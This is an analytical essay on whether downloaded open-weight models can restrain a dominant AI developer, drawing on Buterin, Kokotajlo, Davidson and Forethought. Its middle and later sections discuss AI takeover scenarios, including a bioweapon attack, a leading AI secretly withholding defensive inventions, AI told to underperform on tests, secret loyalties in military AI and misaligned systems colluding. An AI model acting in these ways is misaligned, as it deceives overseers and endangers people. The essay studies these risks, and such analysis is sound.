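# Whether old open-weight AI models can still check a dominant AI developer

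## Released model weights and what it means to check a leader

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The leading AI companies mostly keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access over the internet, but some developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs. A developer cannot recall the copies of a model it has released. Each copy stays the same unless somebody trains it further, while the best AI keeps improving. AI governance researchers disagree about whether such copies can still limit what the most advanced developer does once it is far ahead.

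In July 2024, Meta, the owner of Facebook, published Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. Simon Willison wrote at the time, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, that its benchmark results made it competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models OpenAI and Anthropic had. Anyone who saved the files that week can run the same model today and get answers of the same quality. OpenAI and Anthropic have since had more than two years to build better models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. If one of them, or anyone else with AI as good, tried to turn its lead into lasting control over everybody else, would it matter that people all over the world still have copies of Llama 3.1?

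### What a holder of the weights has

A model's weights, or trained parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, they let the model map an input to an output, such as a question to an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Developers usually withhold the training data and code, so someone with the weights can use the model but could not recreate it.

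Holders can run the model offline on their own machines, where nobody else sees their questions or can refuse them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) also lists several ways to adapt a model: training it further on one's own data (fine-tuning), storing each number in fewer bits to save memory (quantization), and removing parts of it. Fine-tuning can also remove the safety training that makes a model refuse certain requests. This worries people concerned with misuse, for good reason, and it means that a developer cannot rely on built-in refusals to control what holders later do with a model.

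All this takes hardware, and the main constraint is memory. A model needs roughly its number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Each parameter takes two bytes at the usual 16 bits, or half a byte after compression to 4 bits, which somewhat reduces quality. The table shows the range across four published models. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) describes Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a Mac, or on a PC with one consumer graphics card. The parameter count for Meta's larger Muse Spark Open comes from *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026), and the count for the largest model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, comes from its download page. The last column counts datacentre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H100, and leaves out the extra memory a model uses while it runs.

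| Model | Weights published | Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | 80 GB chips at 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 810 GB | about 200 GB | 3 |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion | 1.6 TB | about 0.4 TB | 6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | 18 |

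Three H100s draw about as much power as an electric kettle, so a small firm or a university department can keep Llama 3.1 405B running on them. Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to run. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, points out that being able to download the model doesn't mean being able to run it at home. It uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at each step, which reduces the computation, but all 2.8 trillion have to be held in memory.

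The number of copies a holder can run matters too, especially for jobs such as searching millions of lines of code for flaws. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 US government study, reports that Meta expected to own 350,000 H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds. Llama 3.1 405B at full precision fills eleven of these chips. Meta could therefore have run more than 30,000 copies at once, while a university with 300 chips could have run 27 copies of the same model.

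Skill seems to be the smaller obstacle. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) looks at r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run open-weight models themselves. The paper finds that they gain control over their data, the environment the model runs in and the model's stability, and that they regard commercial services as opaque, unstable and invasive. These people are enthusiasts, and a hospital or a town council would have to hire someone like them.

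It also matters whether people run a model on their own chips, because someone who relies on rented machines can suddenly lose the use of it. By default a developer cannot see what people do with a published model, but Kapoor and colleagues note that a company specialising in hosting models knows which ones its customers run, and could work with the developer to police their use. NTIA cites a comment from the American Civil Liberties Union and others that nothing obliges the big cloud companies to host open-weight models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate that market, and Google is also competing to build the best AI.

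### Why publication cannot be undone

Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues think removal stops many casual users, but anyone determined can still get a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. Licences do little more to prevent unwanted use. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and mention an allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence expressly forbade it.

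The developer of a closed model can change it, restrict who uses it or retire it, and companies regularly retire old models. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it loses this control over downloaded copies, including the ability to repair them. If the model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the developer can post a better version but cannot make anyone install it.

It is reasonable to assume that copies of released weights would survive a government ban on possessing them. Many people would comply, but a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 405B fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and no search could establish that every copy was gone. It is less safe to assume that chips to run the models will remain available, since chips wear out and only a few companies make them.

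### The stock and the flow

Bengio and colleagues estimate that today's open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. The gap stays this small because developers keep releasing new open-weight models. The estimate is therefore very weak evidence of how useful already downloaded models would be if new releases stopped or fell far behind.

That flow depends on the choices of a fairly small number of companies. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without two American releases in one week of October 2026, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Companies can also change their policies quickly. Meta, which released one of the two models, Muse Spark Open, had earlier published the Llama models and then switched to closed ones. Its return to open weights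 is only partial. According to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

Developers might stop releasing model weights because publishing no longer makes commercial sense, because governments forbid it, or because they decide the next model is too dangerous to release. Özcan and colleagues want release to depend on demonstrated safety in any case. If releases stopped, only fixed copies would remain, meaning downloaded weights that nobody has trained further since their release. Their holders could try to improve them, for instance by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), but a leader has every reason to make that difficult.

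### Who the leader might be

The leader is whoever has the most capable AI at a given time, which may not be a company. A consolidator is a leader that tries to turn its advantage into lasting control over others. Most leaders may never try this. The arguments about old open-weight models concern consolidators, and the conclusions differ somewhat depending on who the consolidator is.

A company needs customers and staff, answers to courts, and can hurt people mainly by raising its prices or refusing service. A government has police and can seize chips or ban software, but other governments also have copies of the weights, chips and armies. The hardest case is an AI system acting for itself. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has one branch in which an AI called Consensus-1 takes over the world and kills nearly everyone. Such a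 system may not need human customers, in which case the risk of losing them would not restrain it. Mixed cases are also fairly likely. For example, a company working for a defence ministry has the ministry's powers behind it and faces fewer of the usual commercial restraints.

### Four ways an old model could limit a leader

An old model can serve as an outside option, which is what a person or state can still get after refusing the leader's terms. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, emphasised this when he released Llama 3.1. SiliconANGLE's *Meta introduces Llama 3.1, its biggest and best open-source AI model* reports his argument that people who hold the weights need not fear an organisation cutting off their access, and his estimate that running the 405B model on one's own infrastructure cost about half as much as using GPT-4o. NTIA also mentions this threat, noting that dominant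 firms may cut off start-ups that compete with them.

A free old model limits what the leader can charge, but it doesn't guarantee buyers a share of the leader's improvements. If a job is worth 100 to a buyer with the leader's model and 60 with the old one, the leader can charge at most 40 (ignoring the cost of running the old one). If the leader's model improves until the job is worth 1,000, the leader can charge 940, which leaves the buyer with the same 60. If the buyer's competitors all pay for the better model, the job may also become worth less than 60 with the old one.

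Defence is a more demanding use. Holders might use an old model to find and fix flaws in their software before an attacker exploits them, or to watch for intrusions. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects defenders to win this contest eventually, because developers with good bug-finding AI can clean up their code before they release it. But he imagines defenders with the world's second-best AI, and concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even somewhat keeps up. His essay is therefore a better argument for continuing to release new open-weight models than for the value of those already released.

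A released model can also provide advice and scrutiny from a source the leader does not control. Someone who can consult only the leader's AI has no second opinion on a contract the leader drafted or a news story about the leader. Buterin wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them, to help them withstand manipulation. A fixed copy partly meets that goal because nobody can secretly alter it remotely. But it keeps any flaws or slant its developer left in it, which is a problem if that developer has since become the leader. It also lacks information about events after its training.

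Finally, old models could help deter a takeover. The leader only has to expect trouble, for example because hospitals, power companies and armies can keep working without its services, so deterrence can work even if nobody could defeat the leader. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. A simple calculation supports this argument. Suppose the leader would lose nine times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90 percent, so lowering that chance from 95 percent to 85 would be enough to deter it. A leader with little to lose, such as an AI that expects its owners to shut it down soon anyway, would go ahead at much worse odds.

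### Three positions

On one view, old copies of released models remain a check no matter how far ahead the leader gets, because nobody can take them away and much of what people need from them does not require the best AI.

On one view, a large lead makes old open-weight models irrelevant. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* faults such scenarios for leaving out open-weight models. Replying to critics under that post, Kokotajlo wrote that one year, during a period when AI rapidly improves AI, "is so long that it means irrelevance".

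The remaining view is that whether an old model can still check a leader depends on the job. Each job has a threshold, which is the least capability an old model needs to do it. Some thresholds stay fixed, while others rise as the leader's own AI improves.

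## The case that old copies remain a check

Most people who argue that widely distributed AI can restrain a dominant developer don't distinguish between old models and new ones. Only some of their arguments still apply to a model that has fallen far behind.

Vitalik Buterin makes the case in most detail in his July 2025 reply to *AI 2027*. In the scenario's bad ending, the AI Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors. Buterin objects that *AI 2027* gives the leader almost unlimited powers while leaving everybody else's defences roughly where they are today, even though medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest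 can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings by then.

### Defence may take less capability than conquest

Buterin argues that Consensus-1 needs an attack that kills nearly everyone before anybody can respond, while the defenders only need to keep the attack from being that fast or that complete.

Taking disease as an example, he guesses that better ventilation, filtering and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne infections by a factor of 4. Tests that immediately tell infected people to quarantine might cut it by another factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. If these effects multiply, transmission falls by a factor of 18. Measles is one of the most contagious diseases known, and a person who has it infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. The measures would bring that number down to about one or less, and outbreaks would die out.

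These are rough guesses that assume nearly everyone adopts the measures, and someone designing a pathogen would look for ways around them. Buterin says that an all-out biological war would still be extremely dangerous. He also admits that his measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise), though he thinks neither could produce such a sudden victory. But the defence doesn't have to hold completely, since the leader may not attack if the attack would probably fail in part.

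Much of this doesn't require the best AI. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps are already on sale, and an old model could help a city plan where to put them. Detecting a new pathogen is harder. Buterin also imagines a wearable device that prints and injects treatments against any infection on the spot, which would surely take AI close to the best to design. Still, equipment stays in place after the model that helped design it has fallen behind. A country that used today's open-weight models to prepare would keep most of the benefit, even if those models could not compete with a later leading model.

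In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei worries that capable models might quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic-level viruses, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. If he is right, slow construction and manufacturing would hold the defenders back more than the age of their models, so they would have to start long before the leader turned hostile.

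People may well wait until a problem appears before they build a defence against it. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong with his own objections. In the discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, asked why nobody had built an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis before cases appeared. His question matters for anyone who relies on old models for defence, because the obstacle was probably not a shortage of capable models.

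### Buterin's three preconditions

Buterin says his countermeasures depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run the world's physical security, including protection against germs and drones, and the leader must not control all of them. The leader must also be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. Finally, it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

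He thinks local control could go either way. Some countries have centralised police forces and others don't, and governments may have to rebuild their security quickly as AI improves. They could all come to depend on Palantir, an American company that sells data and AI systems to armies and police forces, or they could choose locally developed and open-source technology. Old open-weight models could help them do the latter, since a police force that runs its own model doesn't need the leading developer's permission. But it would have to adopt the model, build its systems around it and accept worse performance. Unused copies of an old model do not provide local control if every police force has already switched to the leading developer's better service.

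Buterin acknowledges that most security experts do not share his optimism about hacking. He suggests that defending against AI persuasion may only require protecting the people who make important decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and some programmers. But he wants them to have an AI that is only "slightly less" superintelligent than the one trying to persuade them. Kokotajlo doubts that anyone could supply such an AI. In his scenario, no rival of the leading company has AI that is both nearly as good and trustworthy.

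Kokotajlo accepts that the three preconditions might be enough to prevent a knockout blow, but he doesn't think they would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that followed. France might have a power grid that no AI can hack, but it would still face an army of robots and drones from factories in the US and China. Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher, similarly doubts that America's police forces could resist its national military once both run on AI. He suggests that the military could buy its AI from several companies, though he worries that all the systems might be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and cooperate against humans.

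Preventing a knockout blow may be enough for deterrence. A government with cities and citizens has good reason to avoid even a war it would probably win, but an AI with its own robot factories and no need for people has much less reason to avoid one.

### Keeping up

Buterin concedes that his defence fails if nobody keeps up with the leader. He wants technology to spread so that somebody always does, although he doesn't endorse faster AI progress just because the results are open source. He doesn't say how far others can fall behind before the defence fails. If new releases stopped this month and the leader kept improving for several years, his argument would still apply to the filters and sensors that people had already installed, but it would give little reason to expect old copies to cope with new kinds of attack.

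In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argues against proposals to license the development of the most capable models. People with the full model can train it further, study its internals and use it for anything, while customers get a narrow service that the company controls. If AI becomes extremely powerful, Howard argues, the groups with full access could become more powerful than any state, and large differences in power have historically led to violence and subservience. He would rather give society the means to defend itself, because he thinks most people will use AI to create and protect.

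Howard compares full and restricted access to the same model. The holder of an old copy has full access to a worse model, and he gives no reason to think this is better than restricted access to a much stronger one. He expects people with full access to the best models to build their successors faster than anyone else can, which would leave old copies further and further behind. He also argues that AI could help us find the infrastructure that needs protecting, since an AI that can't identify a weak point can't exploit it. This defense works only if the defenders' AI is about as good as the attackers'.

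Mark Zuckerberg gives a more recent version in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were wrong, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He doesn't discuss what happens when one side has the superintelligent lawyer and the other has a model from 2024. Elsewhere he calls even a two-month advantage in AI "incredibly valuable", which suggests that the side with a two-year-old model would be at a serious disadvantage.

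Zuckerberg also concedes that an AI that improves itself might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity, and could then be more capable than everyone else's AI combined. If it ran on 5 percent of the world's computing power, a 100-fold gain in efficiency would make that share equivalent to 500 percent, compared with 95 percent for everyone else. Old models running on all the remaining chips would not match it. Zuckerberg proposes that Meta and other companies build enough computing power to stay competitive.

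### Keeping what one has

Other arguments for open weights don't depend on open models keeping up with the leading developer. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison counted 235 signatories by early August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

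Some of the signatories' claims apply only to recent models. They say, for example, that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to those of attackers, which an old copy will lack once attackers have something much better. But they also argue that organisations with their own models can control their data, avoid dependence on a single provider and keep the knowledge they build up. They recommend using the best models for the hardest problems and cheaper ones for everything else. An old model can provide these benefits, and serve as one of the cheaper models, as long as it is good enough for the task.

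Amodei did not sign the letter, and in his statement for Anthropic he disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. But he agrees that open weights give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. So a prominent critic of the letter accepts the arguments that apply best to old copies.

Events in 2026 made the worry about control more concrete. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that in June the Trump administration effectively forced two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* an Anthropic policy that could silently make a model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing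 system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Neither the withdrawal nor the policy could have affected a downloaded copy. Konwinski nevertheless wants more than old copies, and proposes a research commons with enough money and computing power to work on the most advanced AI.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also signed the letter. Raffi Krikorian, its chief technology officer, explains why in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026). He points out that a company can revoke access only for its own customers. There are already two million open models on Hugging Face, many of which run on a laptop, so "there's no single kill switch to throw". He advises developers who mainly use a closed model to "keep a second model warm", that is, to connect an open model to their product and keep it ready to take over.

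An old copy is a reasonable choice as long as it can do the job acceptably, but switching to one takes preparation. Mozilla surveyed more than 950 developers and found that 79 percent use open models but only 51 percent have deployed them in production, compared with 63 percent for closed models. Having the weights may not be enough for independence. Krikorian thinks control is moving to the software around the model, which determines what the model can access, remember and do. He compares this to farmers who bought their tractors while the manufacturer kept control of the software. A hospital could own its model and still find it hard to leave the dominant developer if that developer's software held all its records.

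Mozilla mixes the two arguments. It urges people to be "owners, not renters", which makes sense for an old model too. But it also emphasises that the performance gap between open and closed models has shrunk to 3 percent, and the gap will stay that small only if developers keep releasing better open models. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) that sets out Mozilla's position calls on Canada, the EU and other middle powers to build open AI together, which is also a plan for new models.

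### Commercial interests

Many of the people making these arguments stand to gain from open weights. Forlini notes that Nvidia sells the chips people need to run them, and that open models could become more important to its business as OpenAI and Anthropic try to rely less on its chips. Replit, which sells software built on other companies' models, would like cheaper ones. OpenAI sells closed models but signed the letter, perhaps because it doesn't want the government deciding which models companies can offer. Zuckerberg's philosophy also describes Meta's product, since Meta says it is the company primarily focused on giving everyone a personal superintelligence.

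The other side has interests too. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only leading AI company that declined to sign, and as defending a business model that Google and OpenAI also depend on. Amodei denies that he wants protection from competitors and says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, finds self-interest everywhere in the debate, including among academics like himself, who need open models for their research.

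This affects how long the support is likely to last, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but training a model takes expensive chips and electricity. Artzi asks where the money will come from. The question is more pressing because, by Krikorian's figures, open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4 percent of the revenue. If the companies that pay for new open models lose interest, there would be no hope of new open models keeping up, although the copies people already have would still work.

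### Could the leader's AI withhold defensive technology?

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. Buterin expects AI to produce the defensive technology, but in the scenario all the best AIs are on the same side. They could fail to produce an invention that would block their takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Demski doubts that even hundreds of leading AI companies would solve this, because they would all train their models with similar methods and data. Kokotajlo adds that the leading company might merge with its rivals or drive them out of business with better products, leaving nobody else to build the defences.

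Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could concentrate power, replied that people might notice the AI holding back. The leading company's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts came up with a great idea that the AI missed, that would be some evidence of holding back. The company could then train the AI to stop, which might even remove the underlying misalignment.

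Kokotajlo thinks the AI could get away with running plenty of impressive defence projects while neglecting only the ones that would actually stop it. He compares this to how the public treats OpenAI. Outside experts could list the ten best things OpenAI could do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and quite plausibly it is doing none of them, but people don't agree that this proves bad intentions. Finnveden replied that OpenAI would probably respond if the US government and most of civil society demanded action, and that a company's staff have similar leverage over their own AI. Kokotajlo granted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he expects the leadership to trust it, with perhaps a few junior employees worried. Like Kokotajlo, Davidson doubts that a company would put in this much effort, and he isn't sure how much it would help.

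Old open-weight models could make Davidson's test more useful, though this exchange doesn't cover them. People outside the company could ask an old copy for its own list of defences, or have it look for faults in a design by the leader's AI. They wouldn't need the company's cooperation, and the leader's AI could not have tampered with a copy kept offline since before that AI existed. The old model might share some flaws with the leader's AI because of similar training, as Demski fears, but it is probably less able to keep up an elaborate deception.

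However, an old copy can only point out missing ideas that it could generate itself. If a defence is so advanced that only the leader's AI could invent it, neither the human experts nor the old model will spot the omission. They may also overlook a subtle fault in a design they only half understand. As its lead grows, the leader could therefore hold back more without anyone noticing.

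## The case that a large lead makes old copies irrelevant

A model that could help someone design a virus when it was released can still do so ten years later. Kokotajlo nevertheless thinks open-weight models would hardly matter during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, which is why *AI 2027* leaves them out.

In *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*, Andrew Dickson objected to this omission. Dickson mainly worries about what terrorists and reckless users might do with open models, but the discussion that followed is also relevant to whether the models could restrain a leader. If a leader can make a terrorist's copy harmless, it can probably do the same to an opponent's copy.

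### How a frightening model could become harmless

The leading company in *AI 2027* is OpenBrain, a fictional American developer. In one branch of the scenario, tests in February 2028 show that OpenBrain's newest AI could plan the release of mirror life and probably destroy the biosphere. Dickson pointed out that if open models stay a year behind, anyone could download a model with that ability by February 2029. The scenario's developers also fear losing control of their AI in 2026 and 2027. A year later, some people would surely run equally capable open models without safeguards, or deliberately let them act on their own. Dickson asked how a rogue AI could be terrifying in 2027 but not worth mentioning in 2028.

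Kokotajlo said he wasn't confident about the answer. He thought a minor developer might release a model in 2028 as good as the best of February 2027, or might decide that releasing it was too dangerous. By then OpenBrain would have many superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, working in the economy and the military. With access to American intelligence data, they would probably discover any group using the open model to build a biological weapon. If they missed a group and it released mirror life, they would know how to stop the organisms, or at least how to keep people safe while the organisms wrecked the biosphere.

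He added that in the branch where AI takes over, the leading AIs would realistically strike first against any rival companies or terrorist groups that posed a real threat. He left this out of the scenario because he thought probably none of them would pose such a threat. A leader can't delete every copy of a published model, but it could destroy the data centres that run the largest models.

The leading AI might not need force to remove its rivals. One commenter imagined the US government asking OpenBrain to test all open-weight models for hidden goals. Even if OpenBrain's AI had hidden goals of its own, it would have a strong reason to test the models honestly, since each one it reported would be a rival removed.

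Kokotajlo's answer is more convincing on whether old copies can check a leader than on whether they are dangerous. To prevent a pandemic, a government has to find every group that is making a virus. Dickson's *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (February 2026) argues that this would take worldwide surveillance of users of open models, backed by military force, by about 2028. He thinks no country could impose this on all the others in time, even if its AI made it technically possible. When he wrote, AI had already begun to help with some of the work of making biological weapons, while the army of superintelligences was "nowhere to be found".

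A consolidator could manage with much less. Most hospitals and cities that run an old model pose no threat to it, so it doesn't have to find them all, only beat the ones that resist. It also doesn't need to repair the damage. Kokotajlo's superintelligences protect people from mirror life because they or their owners want to, but a hostile AI would only have to protect itself.

But his answer assumes the leader's new systems are already at work. A superintelligence that exists only in a data centre hasn't installed any sensors or inspected any laboratories. Until it does, an old model stays about as dangerous and useful as before. So a lot depends on how fast the leader's AI improves and how soon it can act on the physical world.

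Dickson asked for research showing that a year's lag would mean irrelevance during an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo replied that this depends on the speed of progress, and that irrelevance follows fairly naturally from the speed in *AI 2027*. He could cite only the research published with the scenario. He had no survey of expert opinion and wouldn't have trusted one, since hardly anyone has thought seriously about the topic.

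### How a lead grows

The same lag can mean a small gap in capability or an enormous one, depending on how fast AI is improving. If the amount of useful work AI can do doubles every year, a model that is a year behind can do half as much as the best. If progress speeds up until that amount grows tenfold every year, a model that is a year behind can do only a tenth as much. If a month brings as much progress as a year used to, a twelve-month lag equals twelve years of progress at the old pace. For comparison, twelve years before Llama 3.1 came out, AI researchers were celebrating a program that could sort photographs into categories.

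Whether a leader pulls away from its competitors depends on how they all grow. Buterin said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between any two stays the same. Suppose the leader starts with 120 units of capability and a follower with 100, and both double every year. After three years they have 960 and 800, and the leader is still 20 percent ahead.

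If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio between the leader and the follower increases. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, illustrates this for national economies with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size, t is the time in years, and k determines how much a larger size speeds up growth. The same formula can describe AI that helps to improve AI. With the starting values above and k at 0.0025, the leader at first grows 30 percent a year and the follower 25 percent. Their capabilities reach 300 and 200 after two years, and 1,200 and 400 after three. The leader is then three times as capable as the follower, although the same formula applies to both. A few months later the formula gives the leader infinite capability, so it can only describe a phase that ends when some resource runs out.

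Buterin's worst case is a sudden breakthrough, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100. If the leader in the first example made that discovery after three years, it would have 96,000 units to the follower's 800. The follower might make the same discovery six months later and restore the old ratio, but Buterin fears that by then the leader would have found all the other possible improvements too.

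The table adds a fixed copy of the follower's model, which someone saved at the start.

| How AI grows | Leader after 3 years | Follower after 3 years | Fixed copy after 3 years | Leader compared with follower | Leader compared with fixed copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every year | 960 | 800 | 100 | 1.2 times | 9.6 times |
| Faster than exponentially | 1,200 | 400 | 100 | 3 times | 12 times |
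| Doubles every year, then the leader makes a 100-fold breakthrough | 96,000 | 800 | 100 | 120 times | 960 times |

The fixed copy falls behind in every case because it doesn't grow. Even with steady growth, when the follower holds its position, the copy ends up with about a tenth of the leader's capability. Fixed copies can therefore be expected to fall far behind even without an intelligence explosion. Their holders can buy more chips and run more copies at once, which helps with work that can be divided but not with a task that is too hard for the model.

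Followers may do better than these examples suggest, because they can trade with each other and copy the leader. Davidson calculates that a country with less than half of the world's output couldn't outgrow all the others if they formed a trading bloc. The United States has about a quarter. He thinks AI could raise this to about 70 percent if it helped the US as much as the Industrial Revolution helped Britain. But American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad. It might teach workers in German factories to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He also mentions that most economists don't expect human-level AI to speed up growth much.

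All this is much less helpful to someone who relies on a fixed copy. To benefit from the leader's discoveries, people have to build new models or improve the ones they have. Discoveries may also spread more slowly once AI does most of the research, because AIs, unlike human researchers, don't change jobs or talk to friends at other companies.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that open models would soon fall much further behind. Dickson's first post quotes his argument that nearly all important progress in algorithms was happening inside the leading companies, which had stopped publishing it. He therefore expected "far more divergence" over the next couple of years between companies, between countries, and between closed and open models.

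The forecast has done badly so far. In 2025 Dickson cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were about a year behind, and in February 2026 he put the lag at 6 to 12 months. One commenter on the first post suggested this was because the big advance of the time, training models to reason at length before they answer, turned out to be surprisingly easy. Other developers copied it within a few months, sometimes for less than $5,000.

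Aschenbrenner could still be right if later discoveries are harder to copy. Comparisons of released models also leave out whatever the leading companies keep for their own use.

### Billions of AI workers for a few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, explains how a lead in AI could give someone power over others. Today the leaders of a coup need soldiers, and rulers need officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI that is better than the best human experts could replace these people. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of such an AI, if each needs no more computation than a human brain. Because the copies wouldn't need sleep or weekends off, they could do as much work as 5 to 50 billion people.

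Forethought expects fewer and fewer people to have access to the best AI. As training costs rise, only a few projects will be able to compete. The first to automate AI research may then improve much faster than the others. It will probably keep its most dangerous systems to itself and release the rest after a delay. If progress is fast enough, a delay of a few months could mean an enormous gap between its internal systems and the ones it has released. It can also buy more chips, sabotage its competitors or lobby for restrictions on them. Inside the project, AI will replace the human researchers who needed access to the best models, which could leave only a few executives or government officials with access. They might tell the AI to do badly on tests so that nobody else knows how capable it is.

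These people could take over an army of robots and drones by hacking it, or by secretly making its AI loyal to them before the military buys it. A head of state might insist that the machines obey him personally. The plotters could also secretly build an army of their own. They wouldn't necessarily need a large one, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups where the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

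Forethought thinks a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had these capabilities. It therefore wants AI developers to share their best systems with several independent organisations, and governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier. Old open-weight models are a poor substitute for either measure. Forethought warns that auditors whose AI is much weaker than the developer's may fail to detect secret loyalties, and an auditor with only an old copy would be in that position.

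Old models might be more useful inside the army. If some units ran on an open-weight model that predated the leader's AI, the leader could not have built a secret loyalty into it. The plotters would have to defeat those units or keep them out of the way. This might make a coup too risky to attempt, as long as the leader's AI couldn't hack or easily destroy the units.

### How long a lead takes to become control

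The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how long such a lead would have to be.

In the LessWrong discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo wrote that a six-month gap would probably be too large. He feared that defenders with trustworthy AI six months behind a hostile superintelligence would lose, because the superintelligence might think of a strategy their AI had missed or find a way to sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the best AI throughout the intelligence explosion. But at least one of them would still need AI it could trust, and he expects making AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

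Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed fine, because rolling out physical infrastructure and an AI takeover would both take years. Even if a superintelligence can design a better drone in an afternoon, someone still has to mine the metal and build the factory.

He is probably right about drones, but the years of construction help only people who know they are in a contest. In Kokotajlo's scenario, OpenBrain and the American government trust the company's AI, so they help it build the factories. Kokotajlo thinks some academics or small companies might work out in 2028 how to make trustworthy human-level AI. By then it would be too late, and OpenBrain's AI might delay them with regulation and distractions.

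The delay also helps a follower much more than it helps the holder of a fixed copy. Suppose the leader needs three years to build its robots. A follower that is six months behind will have AI as good as the leader's starting model after six months, with two and a half years left to use it. The holder of a fixed copy will have time to install air filters or move a hospital's records off the leader's servers, but its old model won't get any better at dealing with the robots.

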